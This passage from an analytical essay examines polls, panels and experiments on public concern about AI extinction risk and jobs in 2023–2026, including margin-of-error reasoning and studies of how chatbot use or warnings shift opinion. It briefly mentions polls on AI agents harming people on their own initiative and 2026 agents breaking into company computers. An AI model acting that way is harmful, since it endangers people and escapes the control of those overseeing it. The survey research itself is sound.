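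The gap between 9% and 17% is smaller but more informative. Elsey and Moss note that nearly all of their respondents named three causes, while YouGov's seem to have chosen about two on average. Most causes should therefore score higher in the open version. Climate change did, with 58% against 38%, but AI scored lower. Elsey and Moss offer two tentative explanations. People may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible when they see it on a list. Or they may think of it but leave it out because it might look silly, until a pollster's list makes it acceptable. The second explanation is close to Yudkowsky's argument that people hide their worry until others make it respectable.

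Changing a single noun in a poll question can also make the results impossible to compare with earlier ones. When YouGov asked Americans in March 2026 about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, 41% were concerned. Because "a technology" could also mean nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, the figure cannot show whether fear of AI had grown since 2024.

Polls that ask only whether people are "concerned" also don't measure how probable they think the danger is, and their estimates can differ widely. Elsey and Moss mention an earlier American survey by their organisation, Rethink Priorities, in which the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%.

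### Extinction, jobs and misuse

Most polls about AI ask about harm in general, and many people who answer are thinking about work. In mid-2023, YouGov asked Britons what first came to mind when they thought of AI. For 17% it was the end of the world, and for 52% it was everyday effects, such as on jobs and society. YouGov asked again that autumn, the week Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety and warnings about humanity's future were back in the news. Despite the coverage, the shares were almost the same, at 18% and 50%, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*.

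Fear for jobs has grown. McClain and Park report that 71% of Americans in 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup, which asks about the next ten years, found that the share rose from 73% to 79% in a year. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, it rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. McClain and Park found a larger rise among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%, so some of the increase in general concern among the young may be about work.

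Fear for jobs does not always rise with fear of extinction, however. The 2025 YouGov poll that found more concern about extinction also found that fewer Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry. In YouGov's late 2024 poll, 72% were not concerned about losing their own job or hours to AI, so at most 28% were, compared with the 36% who were concerned about the end of the human race.

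The same person can also have both fears. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told The Associated Press in 2026 that his main worry about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He also brought up the *Terminator* films, in which machines try to wipe out humanity, and said he did not know where it would all end. If pollsters asked him only whether he was concerned about AI, his "yes" would not show which fears he had.

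Fear of misuse is harder to separate from fear of extinction. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked Americans whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so on their own. In response, 52% chose people using AI and 33% chose AI agents. The answers show which source of harm worried respondents more, but not how severe a harm they had in mind. Misuse can be catastrophic too, so some of the 52% may fear a catastrophe as much as the others do.

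### The autumn of 2026

By September 2026 the public had heard about the attack on Hugging Face, the Navier–Stokes proof and warnings from inside AI companies of extinction. Pollsters published at least half a dozen surveys within a few weeks. The surveys described here all predate the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

*Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll that finished on 20 September. In the poll, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. Only 11% saw a positive impact, and the rest were unsure or did not answer.

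The poll questioned 1,277 adults and had a published margin of error of three points. That margin applies to a single figure. When someone compares two polls, both contain sampling error, so the margin for the difference is larger. If both polls had random samples of about 1,277 people, it is

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points.

The number 1.96 gives a range that allows for chance in 95 cases out of 100. Here it runs from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 6.8 points, so the polls are consistent with no change. If opinion had stayed the same, two such polls would still differ by three points or more about 12% of the time. Reuters and Ipsos would have needed about 2,000 people in each poll to bring the margin of error down to three points.

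A small rise is still the best single guess, and the calculation does not prove that opinion did not change. But "the highest since March" adds little evidence of a rise. If Reuters and Ipsos had asked the question in seven monthly polls and opinion had never changed, the latest result would still be the highest about one time in seven.

In March and September, Quinnipiac asked in the same words whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm went from 55% to 53%, so this worry did not visibly increase between the two polls. Fear of extinction could still have grown, since a person may expect AI to be helpful in daily life until it causes a catastrophe. In September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure for that question, so we can't tell whether this concern had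 increased.

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports on a poll by The Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 27% thought the pace about right and 8% too slow. The 64% who said "too fast" is 15 points higher than the 49% in the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, but most of that difference could come from the way the two pollsters handled uncertainty. In the 2023 survey, 19% of respondents said they were not sure, while nearly everyone in the later poll gave a definite answer. Among people with a definite answer, the share who said "too fast" was about 60% in 2023 and 65% in 2026.

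CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would harm people on their own initiative, but preferred slowing development to stopping it. Reuters and Ipsos found that 55% thought slower development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. These answers are consistent with real concern, but they too record opinion at only one time.

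YouGov reported rising worry in both the United States and Britain. Its *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18 to 21 September, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings about the technology. Together with the small rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, these reports make it likely that worry grew that month. Quinnipiac's result is a reason to doubt that every kind of worry grew.

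Party politics may also have affected the answers. YouGov found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. President Donald Trump, a Republican, had opposed slowing development, and elections were weeks away. Some respondents may have been judging his policy as well as the technology.

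### Why a gap between two polls has no single cause

Measuring how much ChatGPT changed public opinion would require comparing opinion in 2023 with what it would have been that year without ChatGPT. Nobody can poll the latter, so a before-and-after comparison uses an earlier poll instead. This works only if opinion would otherwise have stayed the same.

That assumption is doubtful for every pair of polls on either side of the release. Between the Sentience Institute's two surveys, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine suggested that an AI system might already be sentient, and the image generator Stable Diffusion appeared. GPT-4 and the two open letters came between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys, and they also complicate the AI Impacts comparison. ChatGPT may also have had an indirect effect, by encouraging rivals to release their own systems and making journalists more interested in the warnings.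 In that case, the rise can't be cleanly divided between ChatGPT and the warnings.

Concern in Pew's survey had risen by only a point in the year before December 2022, so the 14-point jump that followed was not the continuation of a steady trend. In YouGov's British survey, AI was the only cause of extinction that gained, so general pessimism cannot easily explain its rise. Something about AI, or about how people heard of it, changed in those months.

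The choice of dates can matter as much as the choice of event. In Gallup's series, someone comparing 2023 with 2025 would conclude that improving AI had reassured nine Americans in 100. Comparing 2025 with 2026 would suggest it had alarmed eight in 100, and comparing 2023 with 2026 would suggest three years of rapid progress had made almost no difference.

Pollsters also tend to ask about extinction when it is in the news. On 10 September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life ...* (2026) asked Britons whether this possibility was realistic. A poll taken in such a week may record a temporary peak in concern. If the previous poll was taken in a quiet month, the difference between the two will overstate the lasting change in opinion.

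## Panels and experiments on what moves people's views

Opinion polls show that people in the United States and Britain grew more worried about AI after the release of ChatGPT, but polls cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of other events in those months. Researchers can separate them better with panels and experiments. In a panel, they can compare people who started using ChatGPT between two surveys with people who did not. In an experiment, they randomly choose who uses a chatbot or reads a warning. The groups are then alike on average in every other respect, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be luck must come from the chatbot or the warning.

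Only some of these studies asked about the long-run danger of AI. Others asked whether people want AI in hospitals, banks and prisons, and someone can be happy to let a computer read an X-ray while fearing that later AI systems will kill everyone.

### The same Danes, two years apart

In the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, researchers in Denmark asked a large group of adults whether the benefits of using AI in healthcare outweigh the risks. They asked again in 2024. Among the 5,899 people who gave usable answers both times, the share who saw mainly benefits fell from 40% to 35%, and the share who saw mainly risks doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%. The rest thought the two were equal or did not know.

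The five-point fall is the net result of people changing their views in both directions. Among those who had been unsure in 2022, 337 came to see mainly benefits. For the total to fall five points despite this, more than 600 others must have given up that view. A poll that surveyed different people each time would have shown only the net change.

By 2024, 1,195 of the participants had tried ChatGPT. Of those who had been unsure in 2022, 29% of the ChatGPT users came to see mainly benefits, compared with 14% of the non-users. After adjustment for age, sex, education and diabetes, the users' odds of making this change rather than staying unsure were about three times as high. Users who had started with a definite opinion were no more likely than non-users to become more positive or more negative, but they were much less likely to become unsure. Using ChatGPT therefore seems to have helped people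 make up their minds more than it won over sceptics. When the sample was not weighted to resemble the general population, users who had been unsure also had higher odds of deciding that the risks were greater.

The main weakness is that participants chose whether to use ChatGPT. Users were younger and better educated than non-users, and 62% of them already saw mainly benefits in 2022, compared with 35% of non-users. Someone curious about technology may both try a chatbot and become more favorable to AI in hospitals, without the chatbot causing the change. The sample was also unusual, since participants were about 65 on average and nearly half had diabetes.

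Even if using ChatGPT caused the whole gap between 29% and 14%, it changed few people's views. Only 226 of the users had been unsure in 2022, so the gap amounts to about 34 people out of 5,899. The move towards caution was much larger and occurred among both users and non-users, though it was weaker among users. Something other than personal experience with ChatGPT must have caused most of that move.

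### What Dutch newspapers did and did not change

Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, tested whether the Dutch press had set off a moral panic about ChatGPT, meaning a burst of hostile public concern out of proportion to the threat. They surveyed a panel of Dutch adults about ChatGPT four times in 2023. They also collected 2,056 articles about it from 17 print and online outlets and used a program to rate the tone of each sentence that mentioned ChatGPT.

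| | Jan–Feb 2023 | Mar–Apr | Jul–Aug | Sep–Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,212 | 1,083 | 910 | 750 |
| Had heard of ChatGPT | 56% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
| Average expected effect on society (1 = none, 7 = large) | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.09 | 5.11 |
| Average expected direction (1 = makes society worse, 7 = better) | 3.58 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 3.59 |

Dubèl and colleagues found no panic, and report that people's views became slightly more positive over time. Their model compares each answer with the same person's previous one, so this trend covers only the period from the spring onwards, after the first survey. Average opinion dipped between winter and spring, around the time of GPT-4 and the open letter that called for a pause, and had recovered by the autumn. The dip could have happened without anyone changing their mind, because only people who had heard of ChatGPT answered these questions,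 and many of those who answered in the spring had not heard of it in the winter.

Dubèl and colleagues estimated how much coverage each person had seen by combining the outlets that person usually read with what those outlets had published in the four weeks before each survey. People with more exposure learned of ChatGPT sooner. Using a model, they estimate that 54% of heavy news readers who had not yet heard of it would have done so by the next survey, compared with 45% of such light readers. But people who read more negative coverage did not come to expect worse effects on society.

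This is weak evidence that the press has no influence on opinion. The panel members described their reading habits only once, at the start, and nobody recorded which articles they read. The average tone of the coverage stayed about the same all year, so there was little variation in tone that could have shifted opinion. But the same rough measure of exposure did detect an effect on awareness, so a large effect on opinion would probably have shown up too. The questions were about the social effects of one product, and none mentioned extinction.

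### The Swiss survey was probably not a panel

The clearest shift against AI was in Switzerland. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), Baumann, Urman and colleagues surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. They asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make seven kinds of decision: detecting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing job applicants to interview, ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner.

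The average share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" across the seven decisions rose from 24% to 30%. The share saying that only a human should decide, without even taking advice from AI, rose from 18% to 26%. Most people in both years preferred some mixture of human and machine.

Baumann and colleagues call this a two-wave survey, but they appear not to have gone back to the same people. They collected the answers anonymously, used quotas to make each sample resemble the Swiss population, and compared the two years as separate samples without matching individuals. The study is therefore a repeated cross-section, like the Pew and YouGov polls.

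The study has no comparison group that ChatGPT did not reach, but comparing Switzerland's language groups partly makes up for this. The share of respondents who wanted only humans to decide whether to end a patient's therapy rose from 30% to 56% among French speakers, but only from 28% to 32% among German speakers. Both groups got ChatGPT on the same day, so the technology alone cannot easily explain the difference. Baumann and colleagues suggest that newspapers in the two languages may have described AI differently, but they did not analyse the articles. They also compared many groups on many decisions, and the largest difference among so many is usually partly due to chance.

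These results don't concern the long-run danger, because the survey first told respondents to think of AI in use today and its obvious further developments, and to leave aside "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence", such as Skynet in the *Terminator* films. Some people may have thought of Skynet anyway. If more did in 2023 than in 2022, part of the fall in acceptance could reflect a change in what people pictured when asked about AI.

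### Half an hour with ChatGPT

To test how using AI affects people's opinions, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, ran an experiment with 1,041 British adults of working age in July 2023. They randomly assigned 504 participants to instructions that encouraged them to use ChatGPT, and the other 537 to instructions that told them not to. Participants did three tasks like those many office workers do. They improved a rude and badly spelled email about a workplace dispute, judged the persuasiveness of two opposing texts on universal basic income, and answered questions about a difficult passage. The survey typically took about 28 minutes.

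Afterwards, 49% of those who had worked without ChatGPT agreed that "AI poses a serious threat to humanity". The share was ten percentage points lower among those who had been encouraged to use it. Allowing for chance, the true difference is probably between 4 and 16 points. The ChatGPT group was also eight points less likely to want the government to limit some forms of AI, and nine points more likely to expect people like themselves to benefit.

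Before the experiment, Haslberger and colleagues had registered the opposite prediction, that people who saw what ChatGPT could do would fear for their jobs and turn against AI. Fear of losing one's job to a machine stayed about the same, but the ChatGPT group became more supportive of government-funded training. Haslberger and colleagues suggest this is because users expected to do well themselves but worried about other people.

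The result on the threat to humanity bears on the long-run danger, although "serious threat" is vaguer than extinction and participants gave no probabilities. The fall of ten points is hard to justify as a response to evidence, since watching ChatGPT tidy up an email reveals almost nothing about whether people could control its successors. Participants might reasonably have concluded that powerful AI was further away than they had thought. The ChatGPT group's closing comments are slight evidence of this, since they put a little more emphasis on the limits of current AI. But a longer timeline would mainly lower the danger from AI built in the next few decades. The fall looks more like the calming effect of familiarity that research on risk perception would predict.

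The results of this experiment may not generalise. ChatGPT could not run inside the survey at the time, so YouGov recruited only people who already had an account. In the spring of 2023, about 16% of the adults it asked had one. Two-thirds of the participants were men and nearly four-fifths had a degree. Haslberger and colleagues think that complete beginners would have reacted more strongly. They may be right, but beginners might also include more people who had avoided ChatGPT because they distrusted it. The participants answered straight after the tasks, so the effect could have faded within a week. They also saw a chatbot edit text in July 2023, and people who watched a team of agents from 2026 break into a company's computers might come away with a different impression.

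This is close to an experiment on sudden advances, but the ability was not new to most of the participants. In a better test, researchers would first ask people what they think AI can do and how dangerous it will be. They would then show a random half of them something AI had only just become able to do, and ask everyone for a timeline and, separately, a conditional risk. They could use the first answers about what AI can do to check whether the most surprised people changed their estimates most, as Bayes' rule requires.

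### Reading about extinction

Some critics of the extinction debate worry less about whether warnings are true than about what they distract from. The *Nature* editorial that Price criticised complained that talk of doomsday draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

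Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to see either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

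The table compares people who read the headlines about existential risk with people who read none.

| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing a catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI is capable of causing immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (may be chance) |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (may be chance) |
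| Immediate harms are likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 (may be chance) | +0.07 (may be chance) |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was modest, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one step on the five-point scale. On a ten-point version of the scale, the effect could be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run.

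If the warnings distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating did, in May, when readers of the warnings rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This is the best evidence for distraction in the data, but the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair reading.

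Critics could still be right about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result is evidence against distraction in individual readers but doesn't show what happens to research funding or regulators' attention. A ministry that pays for one more expert on extinction may have to do without an expert on discrimination, even though a person can worry about both.

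One result suggests these scales are a poor measure of how bad people think a catastrophe would be. In the June experiment, participants rated the impact of existential outcomes about as high as the impact of immediate harms. Hardly anyone can believe that human extinction would matter about as much as biased hiring. Perhaps respondents gave high marks to everything that sounded serious, and the scale, which stopped at ten, left them no way to rate extinction higher. They rated existential outcomes as less likely than immediate ones, and that comparison is easier to trust.

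Participants in the experiment answered immediately after reading, and the comparison group read nothing, so part of the effect may come from reading any alarming news about AI. The question about capability also asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, which combines what AI could do with what it will do. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

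Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to produce a lasting public movement, and that concern about AI rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Some of them work for organisations that want the public to press for AI regulation, so they have a practical reason to look for messages that work. Their advice could be right whatever the long-run danger, because it concerns how to mobilise people rather than whether people believe the warnings. A campaigner who talks about jobs may gain supporters who still think extinction far-fetched.

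### An evening at Harvard

The people in these experiments saw a chatbot or a few headlines, but about 180 people at Harvard University heard a full argument on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. He then answered questions from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, for about 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13 minutes. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

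*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, such as 5–20% or 40–60%, before and after the event. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

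The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look larger than it was. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

| How much people had heard of the arguments before | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
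| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One further person had heard nothing at all.)

The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title. Before Soares began, the median attendee already put the danger at around 50%, compared with 5% for the AI researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, who answered a similar question without the assumption that nobody interferes. The result therefore cannot show how the general public would react. People who come to such a talk may be unusually open to its message, but they may also be harder to persuade because many of them already knew the arguments.

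The lack of a control group matters less here than in a comparison of polls taken a year apart. Only about an hour passed between the two surveys, so no new model or scandal can explain the change, and 29 increases against six decreases would be very unlikely if people had answered at random. Something about the event changed their answers, but we cannot know whether it was the arguments, the speaker's confidence, the mood in the room or a wish to give the answer the organisers seemed to want. To find out, Kestin and Soares would have needed a second, randomly chosen audience that heard an equally skilled speaker argue that AI will be safe. If that audience had moved just as far in the other direction, the change at Harvard would show mainly that good speakers are persuasive.

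Another problem is that 40 people answered before the event but not after it, and some of them may have left unimpressed. If 23 of the 40 had lowered their estimates and the rest had kept theirs, the decreases would have equalled the increases. That is a strong assumption, but nobody can rule it out. Soares also had an interest in the result, since he was both the speaker and one of the two people who wrote up the survey.

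The pattern in the table would appear if people respond to evidence, since an argument can inform someone who has never heard it but should hardly move someone who weighed it years ago. It would also appear if newcomers were easier to sway because they did not yet know the best replies. Experts tend to have replies of their own already. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts named what they saw as the main misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that people dismiss it as impossible, while another insisted that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all".

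In ten earlier surveys with 50 participants each, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction before and after they read or watched a news item about it. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, almost as many points as at Harvard, where the starting estimate was far higher. Those surveys had no control group either, so the same wish to please may have inflated both results.

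### Using, reading and listening

The studies used different measures, so nobody can rank the three routes by strength. A ten-point fall in the share of people who agree with a statement cannot be compared in size with a six-point rise in an average probability. But the results differ in direction.

| Study | What people met | Does it concern long-run danger? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish panel | ChatGPT, if they chose to use it | No, AI in healthcare | Unsure users more often came to see benefits |
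| Dubèl and colleagues | Ordinary news about ChatGPT | No, one product's effect on society | Awareness rose faster; no visible effect on opinion |
| Baumann and colleagues | Everything that happened in 17 months | No, seven kinds of decision | Acceptance of AI fell |
| Haslberger and colleagues | ChatGPT, assigned by chance | Partly, in one question about a threat to humanity | Fewer people saw a serious threat |
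| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines, assigned by chance | Yes, and present harms too | AI seemed more capable of causing a catastrophe |
| Kestin and Soares | An argument for extinction, by choice | Yes | The average estimate rose |

People who used the technology became calmer, while those who read or heard a warning became more worried. These reactions are compatible because the two groups learned different things. Using ChatGPT shows people what today's AI is like when it works as intended. A headline about extinction shows them that somebody takes the possibility seriously, and a talk also gives the reasons. Only the reasons can be checked for errors, so people who change their minds because of an argument can more easily find out later if they were wrong.

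After ChatGPT was released, millions of people tried it and many more read the warnings that followed. The calming effect of using it and the alarming effect of the warnings may have partly cancelled out in the polls, though the calming effect was probably smaller. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose by 14 points. If trying AI lowers the share of people who see a serious threat by ten points, as in the British experiment, those new users would have lowered the national figure by only 1.4 points. Most polls could not detect a change that small, and it would be even smaller if the effect wore off.
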